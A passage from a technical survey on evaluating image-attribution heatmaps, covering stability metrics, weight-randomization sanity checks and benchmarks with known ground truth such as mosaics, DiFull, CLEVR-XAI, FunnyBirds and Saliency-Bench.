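| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 → 0.26 | 1.88 → 1.72 | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 → 0.29 | 2.38 → 1.88 | 1.18 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.93 | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |
| Square (not smoothed) | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

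Since the maps have length 1, two maps with a cosine similarity of 0 are $\sqrt2\approx1.41$ apart. A distance of 1.16 corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.33, and 0.59 to 0.83. Smoothing therefore made the ImageNet maps much more stable but hardly changed their infidelity. Neither score got worse in any of the nine comparisons.

The last row shows a map that Yeh and colleagues computed to minimize infidelity when square patches are removed, which is also how the table measures infidelity. As expected, its infidelity is by far the lowest on all three datasets. On ImageNet it is also the least stable map in the table, so making a map more faithful on this measure does not necessarily make it more stable.

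Too much smoothing can also make explanations less faithful. When Yeh and colleagues widened the neighbourhood on MNIST, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) likewise states that averaging can greatly reduce faithfulness, and presents Yeh and colleagues' theorem as an exception that depends on its assumptions.

Other evidence on faithfulness is mixed. Yeh and colleagues' largest improvements in infidelity, from about 4.1 to 1.84, were for gradient and guided backpropagation maps on MNIST that were not multiplied by the pixel values. They measured infidelity for those maps with a noisy reference image. In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) evaluated 13 attribution methods on networks that read documents and judged this version of infidelity unreliable. SmoothGrad also lowered scores on Hesse and colleagues'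 single-deletion test. The evidence that smoothing improves stability is strong, but its effect on faithfulness seems to depend on the test and the amount of smoothing.

Training a network to resist adversarial attacks can also stabilize its maps. Yeh and colleagues measured a max-sensitivity of 0.21 for the gradient on an MNIST network trained this way, compared with 2.32 on an ordinary network. Infidelity also fell, from 2.42 to 0.36. The drop in infidelity may be partly an effect of scale, because the squared errors shrink when a network's output responds less to every change, whatever the map looks like.

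### Whether a map should be stable

A method that returns the same map for every image gets a perfect score on every metric in this section. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge this about max-sensitivity, and it also holds for the relative metrics, because a constant map makes their numerator zero. A constant gradient map is correct for a linear model, but it gets the same stability score as a constant map for a network that recognizes some birds by their beaks and others by the branches behind them, where a constant map is wrong.

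A heatmap can be unstable because of the network rather than the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that their results do not mean the attribution methods are broken. The gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both images, and the two maps differ because the network is fragile. A method that hid this difference would misrepresent the network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable a heatmap should be depends on what it is for. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters in one image but not in the next. Someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images, such as which features distinguish two diseases, needs the influences that hold across similar images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that a map used for this second purpose may have to be even more stable than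 the network.

Stability scores are only useful alongside a faithfulness test and a record of the network's logits and hidden activations. If the heatmap changes while these stay nearly the same, the explanation method probably caused the change. If the logits and activations also change, the new heatmap may be correct. Checking only that the predicted class stays the same is a weak control, because a network can reach the same class in different ways. Even this check is off by default in Quantus.

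A stability test could also restrict which input changes count. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes a definition under which a stable explanation changes little when unimportant features vary slightly. Under this definition, a heatmap may change when the bird's beak changes but should change little when noise is added to the sky. However, applying the definition requires knowing which features are unimportant to the network, which is what the heatmap is supposed to show.

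### A reliability index

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, replace the worst case with an average. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) is

$$\mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1+\Delta(x)},$$

where the drift $\Delta(x)$ is the average distance between the original map and the maps after small, ordinary changes. The index is 1 for a map that never moves and approaches 0 as the drift grows. An average is easier to estimate from samples than a maximum, and it better reflects what a user will normally see, but it can hide rare large jumps.

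Each version of the index uses a different change. ERI-S adds noise to the input, ERI-R introduces redundant features, ERI-M compares stages of the network's training, ERI-D shifts the data, and ERI-T compares successive moments in a time series. All of them convert drift into a number between 0 and 1, but that number still depends on the map's scale. In the two-patch example, a drift of 0.283 gives an ERI of 0.78, and doubling the scores lowers it to 0.64.

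Most of the experiments use brain recordings, movement sensors and electricity demand. With added noise, Integrated Gradients had a drift close to 1 on all three, for an ERI of about 0.5, while random scores drifted by between 6 and 33. Other results are hard to interpret. SHAP has a drift of −0.29 between training stages on the movement data, but drift is an average distance and cannot be negative. Random scores drift less over time than Integrated Gradients on every dataset. MCIR, a method based on statistical dependence between features, has a drift of exactly zero throughout, but Sengupta and colleagues note that this is by construction.

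Sengupta and colleagues also tested the constant-map objection. They trained a linear model on the features that each explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the variation it could predict. With a constant explanation, which had an ERI-T of 1, the model predicted essentially nothing. With Input×Gradient, which had an ERI-T of only 0.21, it predicted 87%. The authors conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The result for the constant explanation supports the claim that reliability is not sufficient, but the result for Input×Gradient counts against the claim that it is necessary.

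For images, the ERI study reports a nearly perfect ERI-S of 0.99 for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. However, the maps mainly marked edges, and the deletion curve did not fall steadily as pixels were removed. For the same method and dataset, Yeh and colleagues reported a max-sensitivity of 1.08, which is closer to the 1.41 of unrelated maps than to the 0 of unchanged maps. The two studies used different networks and amounts of noise. Yeh and colleagues also measured the largest change instead of the average and scaled every map to length 1. The definition of ERI does not include this scaling, so a map with small scores can get a high ERI even if its pattern changes completely.

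## Sensitivity to the model's learned weights

Randomization tests replace the network's learned weights with random numbers and keep the image fixed, unlike stability tests, which change the image. A heatmap that barely changes scores poorly, because it cannot depend much on what the network learned. For the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient map is ideal in this respect because it equals the weights, $(w_1, w_2)$, and so changes whenever they do.

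### The tests of 2018

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the idea in three versions:

- **Cascading randomization.** The experimenter gives the output layer new random weights and computes a new map, then does the same for the layer below, and so on until the whole network is random.
- **Independent randomization.** The experimenter randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others trained.
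- **Label randomization.** The experimenter shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network on them until it gets more than 95% of those images right. This network can only have memorized the labels, and on new images it does no better than chance. The test compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), and ran the label test on these two datasets. They compared maps using Spearman's correlation, with and without absolute values, and two image-processing measures, SSIM and HOG. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average, spread and pattern of the scores in small windows, while the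 HOG measure compares the directions of local edges.

| Method | With random weights | With shuffled labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks into separate pieces | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, Input×Gradient | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline stays | Mixed |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but the map still marks the digit | Fail |

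Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues also used a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map looked practically the same after they randomized all the weights.

Many papers still cite these verdicts from 2018, although the verdicts do not cover transformers and some have not held up. Even the original data leave some doubt about Grad-CAM. Its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed as high as those of guided backpropagation, so it would have failed by that measure.

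### Why a map can survive random weights

A convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a one-layer network that slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding units are on. In an area of uniform colour, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and others off, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter's weights are. Guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector.

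When a photograph shows a single object on a plain background, a trained network is likely to rely on the object's edges. A random network's map can highlight the same edges, so the two maps can look alike even though the explanation method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore put several objects, including a digit and a shape, into one image and trained one network to recognize the digit and another the shape. The maps marked whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version of the test.

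Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values have another reason to keep the outline of the object. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the multiplication carries the image's own pattern into the map, whatever the weights. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are black, with a value of zero, and the rest are equally bright. Two sets of completely unrelated random gradients, multiplied by these pixel values, give two maps that are zero in the same places. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels is bright, the rank correlation between the absolute scores is

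$$\rho = \frac{3(1-q)}{3(1-q)+q^2},$$

which for $q = 0.2$ is 0.98. With the signs kept, and positive and negative gradients equally likely, the correlation is 0.

This explains the mixed results of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient. The rank correlation of their signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as Adebayo and colleagues randomized the top layers, while the correlation of absolute scores stayed high. Integrated Gradients passes the test because its signs are meaningful, which makes the signed result the relevant one. Someone who sees only absolute values could still mistake a random network's map for a real explanation.

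### Noise gets the best score

Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on cascading randomization, but Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that both do well on a removal test. The researchers tested three convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image one after another. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that removal tests have their own faults, and several of the researchers had helped to create LRP. But they also give two reasons, independent of the removal test, to distrust the randomization scores.

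One is that the similarity measures reward noise. For a small window in two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is the product of two factors. One compares the average scores and is never larger than 1. The other compares how the scores vary within the window:

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)+C}{\mathrm{var}(A)+\mathrm{var}(B)+C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If one of the maps is random noise, the covariance is zero on average and this factor nearly vanishes. Noise therefore gets the lowest similarity, which is the best score. Binder and colleagues prove the same for rank correlation and mean squared error, as long as the two maps would not otherwise be negatively correlated.

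Adebayo and colleagues had in effect already measured this when they compared maps of 50 ImageNet images to random noise to calibrate their scale. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero on all four measures.

The effect also distorts comparisons between real methods. Suppose two methods pick up the same pattern, and the patterns before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.6. If the second method also adds unrelated noise with the same variance as the pattern, its correlation falls to 0.3, and it seems to depend far more on the weights than the first. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which may be why the plain gradient did so well in 2018.

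Normalization adds a smaller distortion. Adebayo and colleagues scaled maps by their extreme values, which a single unusual pixel can change substantially. Binder and colleagues recommend dividing by the square root of the average squared score, which depends on every pixel.

### What random top layers leave in place

The other reason is that the top layers are randomized first. While the lower layers are still trained, the network has the form $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained part and $g$ the random part. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, no choice of $g$ can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map has to give that pixel a score of zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above its twelfth layer and found that, in the LRP maps, the surface of a lake and an area of grass stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and a golfer's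 flagstick stayed visible.

Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose half the inputs to a unit are each at least $K$ times as large as any in the other half, and the unit gets new random weights from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong inputs together push the unit up, the probability that the weak ones contribute as much is at most

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arctan K}{\pi},$$

or 6% for $K=5$. The regions that excited the trained layers most will therefore usually dominate the map of the partly random network too.

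In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with their original values, and the LRP maps hardly changed. A completely different map would have misrepresented the network, which still behaved much as before.

Binder and colleagues conclude that a randomization test can show whether the weights affect a map at all but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. Their argument about the order in which layers are randomized is strongest when part of the network is still trained. It does not explain why a guided backpropagation map stays the same once every layer is random. This may happen because random networks also respond to edges.

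### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, first compared the two orders of randomization on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In both orders, accuracy on ImageNet fell to chance after the first step. The maps changed faster when randomization started with the layer nearest the image, and the differences between methods shrank. Maps from guided backpropagation and a version of LRP, which had seemed almost insensitive to the weights, now changed noticeably. The ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders end with the same kind of fully random network, so the choice of order affects only the steps in between.

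They then proposed two new tests. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test), deals with noise by adding random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the resulting maps for each network, then comparing the trained network's average with the randomized network's. The similarity rose most for gradient-based methods such as SmoothGrad, as expected if noise had been improving their scores, and barely changed for guided backpropagation. The gap between the best and worst method narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

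Efficient MPRT does without a comparison of the two maps. It sorts a map's scores into 100 bins and calculates the entropy, $\xi = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. The result is the relative increase in entropy once every layer is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random network}) - \xi(\text{trained network})}{\xi(\text{trained network})}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network's output carries little information, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered than a map of the trained network. The method needs only two maps per image, one before the weights are randomized and one after. Pure noise does not score well, because its entropy is equally high in both maps.

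Hedström and colleagues ranked ten methods and a random map on VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The ranking differed greatly from the original test's. Guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the best-known result of 2018. No method was best on all four networks. The random map ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below it by a small margin. Every method's heatmaps changed at least somewhat after randomization, so Hedström and colleagues consider all ten to pass a yes-or-no test. Using MetaQuantus, a framework for checking how reliable metrics are, they found that one of the new tests scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, often narrowly.

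The entropy test has a weakness of its own, because entropy does not depend on where the scores are. Take a map of four patches with the scores (1, 0, 0, 0) and two possible maps after randomization:

| Map after randomization | Rank correlation with the original (lower is better) | Relative increase in entropy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | −0.33 | 0 |
| (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0) | 0.77 | 1.47 |

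In the first row, the bright patch has moved to the opposite end, but the entropy test detects no change. In the second row, the same patch is still the brightest, but the test gives a high score because the values are more varied. The change in guided backpropagation's ranking is therefore good evidence that the 2018 result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured change, but weaker evidence that guided backpropagation explains a network better than the gradient does.

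### Vision transformers and the choice of measure

Recent work on vision transformers has mostly used the test to check newly proposed maps. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of DeiT-small from the top block downward and shows example maps that degrade. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies cascading randomization to HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch. The maps change a good deal but appear more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

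The choice of similarity measure matters even more in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a transformer with a built-in heatmap. After full randomization, the rank correlation between the patches in the new and original built-in maps was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity barely registered this change, at 0.963. It is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores, because two unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 20% around the same positive average reach 0.96. RISE and a form of attention rollout had cosine similarities even closer to 1, while Integrated Gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628.

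A similar disagreement appears in convolutional networks. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16 and reports that maps from its SplitLRP method are nearly identical to the originals by rank correlation (1.00) and HOG (0.99), but not by SSIM (0.45 to 0.56). *Playing the network backward* randomizes the whole network and, citing Binder and colleagues, does not use SSIM. But it still uses the rank correlation of absolute scores, which ignores changes of sign and which noise also lowers.

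### Passing with a useless map

Sarpong and Commey call the randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still give users no helpful information. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and print the result as a heatmap. New weights would produce an entirely new map, so the program would pass, although its maps would be unrelated to how the network makes its predictions. Binder and colleagues' work also qualifies the claim that passing is necessary, because a map should change only as far as randomization changes what the network responds to.

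Small modifications can also make a failing method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all classes instead of using only the chosen class's gradient, and zeroes out pixels judged irrelevant. With this change, Input×Gradient and LRP pass. The paper says only that the change may also improve the maps.

Testing stability as well catches some useless maps, because a good map should have a high sensitivity to the weights and a low sensitivity to slight changes in the image, the quantity that max-sensitivity measures. Three methods that explain nothing would score as follows:

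| Method | Change after slight noise in the image (low is good) | Change after randomizing the weights (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | Usually small | None |
| New random map every time | Large | Large |
| Random map seeded by the weights alone | None | Large |

The edge detector fails the weight-sensitivity test, and the method that draws a new random map each time fails the stability test. Computing the random map twice for the same image and network would also reveal that method's flaw. The third method passes both tests perfectly because it gives the same meaningless map for every image and a different one for every network. Removing the patches it ranks highest would show that the map is meaningless, because on average those patches would matter no more to the network than patches chosen at random.

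## Tests in which the right answer is known

Some researchers build images or networks for which they can say in advance where high scores belong, rather than inferring from damaged copies of an image which pixels the network relied on. These tests are only as certain as their assumptions about what the network uses, and some of those are much safer than others.

### Mosaics of several photographs

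The grid pointing game, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2021, joins photographs of different classes into one image, usually in a two-by-two grid. The experimenter computes a heatmap for the class of one photograph and measures how much of the positive score falls on that photograph. If $M^+_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ with negative scores set to zero, the result for photograph $x_i$ is

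$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} M^+_p}{\sum_{p} M^+_p}.$$

A map that marks only the right photograph scores 1, and a map spread evenly over four photographs scores 0.25. The test needs only class labels. The score doesn't depend on whether the network recognizes a bird by its beak or by the branches behind it, because both are in the same photograph.

The game assumes that the network finds evidence for a class only in the photograph of that class. To make this more likely, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence. The assumption can still fail. In one of their mosaics, which included two breeds of dog, occlusion marked both dogs in its map for the first breed. Features of the second dog did influence the score for the first breed, so the game penalized a map that may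 have been accurate.

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, use a similar score with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Their Focus score is the share of positive scores on the two target photographs, so a random map gets about 0.5. They tested six methods on three convolutional networks and four datasets. These are the average scores on two of the datasets:

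| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | LRP | Grad-CAM++ | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs vs. Cats, AlexNet | 96.4% | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, VGG16 | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Dogs vs. Cats, ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 36.2% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
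| ImageNet, VGG16 | 63.5% | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 60.7% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM came first in eight of the twelve combinations of network and dataset, LRP in three and LIME in one. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested LIME on only two datasets because it is slow. LIME scored 0.97 with VGG16 on cats and dogs, but between 0.67 and 0.80 on a harder collection of museum artworks.

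SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had Focus scores close to random. This is only weak evidence against SmoothGrad, because the Focus score sets negative values to zero and the sign of a gradient does not show whether a pixel is evidence for or against the class. The result for Integrated Gradients is more surprising, because the signs of its values do show this.

A low score can also result from a flaw in the network. Arias-Duart and colleagues therefore search for pairs of classes with low scores and examine the maps. In one mosaic, the Grad-CAM map for the class "peacock" on ResNet-18 also marked the head of an iguana, which has a round patch that resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. The Focus score was 0.49, compared with 0.82 for a mosaic in which the patch was hardly visible. If the network does confuse the two patterns, the map correctly showed a weakness in the network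 despite its low score.

### Adding the negative scores

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, extended the Focus score to negative values. They count positive scores as true positives ($tp$) on the target photographs and as false positives ($fp$) on the others. They count negative scores as false negatives on the target photographs and as true negatives ($tn$) on the others. The Focus score is then the precision, $tp/(tp+fp)$. They also add several other standard measures, including specificity, $tn/(tn+fp)$.

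No method did well on all of these tests. On ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best average precision with ResNet-50 but the fifth best with VGG11, where Grad-CAM came first. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP overall, although every method's average specificity on ResNet-50 was below 0.6. The B-cos networks, which have built-in explanations, had high precision but a specificity near zero.

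Specificity is harder to interpret than precision. Suppose a map has positive scores totaling 95 on the target photographs and 5 on the others, and almost no negative scores. Its precision is 0.95, but its specificity is close to zero because $tn$ is. Nearly all the positive scores are in the right place, and specificity is low only because the map shows almost no evidence against the class.

Fresz and colleagues also compared easy and difficult mosaics. On ResNet-50, the ranking of methods by precision was much the same across mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, with an agreement of 0.88 (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). For two similar breeds of Swiss mountain dog, agreement was only 0.25. The same dog mosaics tended to be difficult for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and SHAP, which would be expected if the network was responding to features that both breeds share. With the cats and cars, a mosaic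 that was difficult for one method was often easy for another, which suggests that the methods caused more of the errors.

Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that mosaics avoid the distribution shift of removal tests, because every photograph is intact and only the borders are unnatural. Accuracy figures from Fresz and colleagues cast some doubt on this. ResNet-50's top prediction was "tabby" for 27% of the cat-and-car mosaics and "sports car" for 17.5%, so it was neither for more than half. Some of the other predictions may have been nearly right, because ImageNet has other classes for cats and cars. But a network trained on photographs of one main object may not process four at once in the usual way.

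### Networks with disconnected regions

Rao and colleagues removed the doubt about shared features by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph in a two-by-two mosaic passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own copy of the final classifying layers. The score for the top-left photograph's class is therefore

$$f_c(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = g_c(x_1),$$

where $g_c$ is the network applied to one photograph. Nothing in $x_2$, $x_3$ or $x_4$ can change the output, so any score on those photographs is an error by construction. Such a score breaks part (b) of the Sensitivity axiom. A removal test cannot give the same guarantee, because the fill can still influence the network.

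The bottom-right photograph belongs to the same class as the top-left one. A method that marks whatever looks like the class, whether or not the network uses it, will mark both photographs.

The plain gradient, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation got nearly perfect scores. This was almost guaranteed, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the model's output.

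Grad-CAM marked both photographs of the repeated class. A small invented example shows why. Suppose one feature map responds equally to both photographs and not at all to the other two, while the class score depends only on the top left. With one position per photograph, Grad-CAM averages the gradient over four positions and gets 1/4:

| | Top left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the feature map | 1 | 1 |
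| Gradient at this position | 1 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM: average gradient × value | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient at this position × value | 1 | 0 |

Averaging discards the information about which position the network used. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, did not have this problem.

It is less clear how much this failure matters in ordinary networks. In a standard ResNet, the class score depends on the average of each feature map, so the gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses no information. Grad-CAM should be more misleading in networks that treat positions differently. Rao and colleagues give the example of a network that has learned to base its decision on one fixed part of the image.

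RISE did poorly on both the grid pointing game and DiFull, although it had the best deletion and insertion scores in Petsiuk and colleagues' experiments. Rao and colleagues attribute this to its random masks, because irrelevant pixels get credit when they happen to be visible along with relevant ones. Using more masks would not solve the problem entirely, because in the standard formula a pixel with no effect still gets the average class score over all masked images, which is usually above zero. This does not affect the deletion and insertion metrics, which use only the order of the pixels, but it counts as an error in a metric based on each pixel's share of the total attribution.

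Rao and colleagues also tested a less artificial version, DiPart, in which the four photographs pass through the convolutional layers together and only the final layers are separate. Some information can then leak across the borders. The results were much the same.

DiFull cannot show whether a map marks the right pixels within a photograph, because a map that spread its score evenly over the top-left photograph would get a perfect result. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, the extended version of the study, therefore treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. It also reports that LRP usually passes, but that someone could rewrite a network to make LRP give high scores to pixels with no influence, without changing the network's outputs.

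### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers usually compute Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and Integrated Gradients at the image itself. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes the comparison unfair, because Grad-CAM then explains only the end of the network and works with features that already correspond to large parts of objects. To compare the methods at the same layer, they split the network into two parts,

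$$f(x) = f_{\text{explain}}\big(f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big),$$

and apply every method to $f_{\text{explain}}$, treating the output of $f_{\text{pre}}$ as if it were the image. Moving the split from the image to the last convolutional layer changes how much of the network each method has to explain.

On the grid pointing game, comparing the methods at the same layer removed most of Grad-CAM's lead. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM when computed at the last layer. When computed at the input image, they put positive scores on the wrong photographs almost as often as on the right one. Grad-CAM also did very badly when Rao and colleagues computed it at the input image. On VGG19, Grad-CAM and most related methods had median scores there below 0.25, the score of a uniform map. The original study tested VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the extended version found the same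 pattern on seven convolutional networks.

LRP did well at every layer, but only with certain rules. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly LRP favours positive contributions as it passes scores back through the network. The maps localized poorly with $\gamma$ values up to 0.01, especially at the image, and well with values of 0.25 and above. The extended study suggests that a high $\gamma$ mainly carries the signs from the last layer back to the image and ignores negative contributions, so LRP's high test scores may not mean that it explains the early layers well.

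Blurring also helped, and after a strong blur, Integrated Gradients maps computed at the image beat Grad-CAM maps from the last layer. Song and colleagues saw a similar effect on ROAR scores, but there is a better reason for the improvement here, because blurring before discarding the negative scores lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose the target photograph has positive scores totalling 10 and negative scores totalling −6, and another photograph has 9 and −9. The grid pointing game counts only the positive scores, which gives 10/19, or 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected by chance with two photographs. But the net totals are 4 and 0, so the map did distinguish the photographs.

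Blurring improved Input×Gradient on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues think batch normalization scrambles the signs. The strongest blur they used was 257 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel photographs in the mosaic. A map blurred this much can identify the right photograph but shows little about which part of it mattered.

### Rendered scenes with questions

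*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, a dataset for testing whether networks can answer questions about images. Each scene has three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. For a question such as "What colour is the small sphere?", the program that generates the scene also identifies exactly which pixels show the sphere.

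The benchmark has 10,000 scenes, with 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that can involve several. Arras and colleagues tested ten methods on a Relation Network, which does well on CLEVR, using two measures. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total score that falls on the target. If the target contains K pixels, relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on it. For example, if two target pixels score 6 and 1 and two background pixels score 2 and 1, the mass accuracy is 7/10. The two highest scores are 6 and 2, and only the 6 is on the target, so the rank accuracy is 1/2.

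This design has two advantages over tests that use photographs of single objects. The images are unaltered and come from the same source as the training images. The same scene also appears with different questions, so the correct region changes while the image stays the same. An edge detector would give the same map for every question, and always marking the centre, where photographers tend to put their subject, would do little to improve a map's score.

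The test assumes that the network needs only the target object to answer correctly. The design of the scenes makes this more plausible, because the plain background contains no clues and objects often stand close together or partly hide one another, so the network can't easily rely on the empty space around them. But to find "the small sphere" in a scene with a large sphere, the network may have to compare the two. An accurate map could then give the large sphere some credit and lose points for it. The assumption is probably safest for simple questions about an object that differs from all the others in the scene.

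### Birds with removable parts

FunnyBirds, by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), uses computer-generated birds whose parts, such as the beak or wings, can be left out. To remove a beak, the software renders the same bird again without one, so the image shows whatever was behind the beak instead of a grey patch or hole. The drop in the network's output estimates how important the beak was, and the experimenter compares this estimate with the heatmap's scores for the beak.

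Removing parts from a rendered bird lets the experimenter measure what the network uses instead of assuming it. A bird without a beak may still be unfamiliar to a network trained only on complete birds, so the result also depends on the training images. Removing one part at a time underestimates the importance of redundant parts, as single-deletion correlation does. A plain, rendered bird made of a few interchangeable parts also gives a network far fewer ways to reach its answer than a photograph does.

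Researchers still use the benchmark. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, include it among the faithfulness tests of a new method that builds heatmaps from recognizable features such as "yellow beak". They report that ConEx consistently outperforms earlier methods across their experiments. FunnyBirds suits the method particularly well, however. ConEx weights each feature $k$ by the relative drop in the class probability $p_c$ after removing it,

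$$w_k = \frac{p_c(x)-p_c(x\setminus k)}{p_c(x)+\epsilon},$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. FunnyBirds also judges importance by the drop after removing a part, so ConEx calculates something close to what the benchmark measures, much as RISE does on deletion and insertion.

### Outlines of the object

Benchmarks of photographs often use outlines drawn by people as the right answer. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined eight image datasets, with tasks that range from recognizing a person's gender to finding tumours. People marked the relevant regions in five of them, including radiologists for the lung scans. For the other three, which show pets, actions and common objects, Zhang and colleagues used the foreground as a substitute for human explanations. They evaluated six attribution methods on convolutional networks, as well as the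 attention of ViT-B/16.

One of their main measures is intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|\text{map}\cap\text{outline}|}{|\text{map}\cup\text{outline}|}.$$

Suppose a network recognizes dogs by their heads, and the head takes up a fifth of the dog in a photograph. A map that marks exactly the head has an IoU of 0.2, while a map that marks the whole dog has an IoU of 1. The second map scores much higher but shows less accurately what the network uses. The pointing game avoids this error because a point on the head counts as a hit.

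Neither measure depends on the network's behaviour. The outlines are the same for every network, even one that has learned to tell men from women by the objects around them. Overlap with an outline therefore measures localization, not faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction. They call localization "alignment" and measure faithfulness separately with the insertion curve.

There is also nothing to outline when the right answer is that something is absent. In Saliency-Bench's lung dataset, 2,625 images show a nodule and another 2,625 have none to mark, although a doctor might well want to know why a network judged a scan to be clear.

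### From artificial images to photographs

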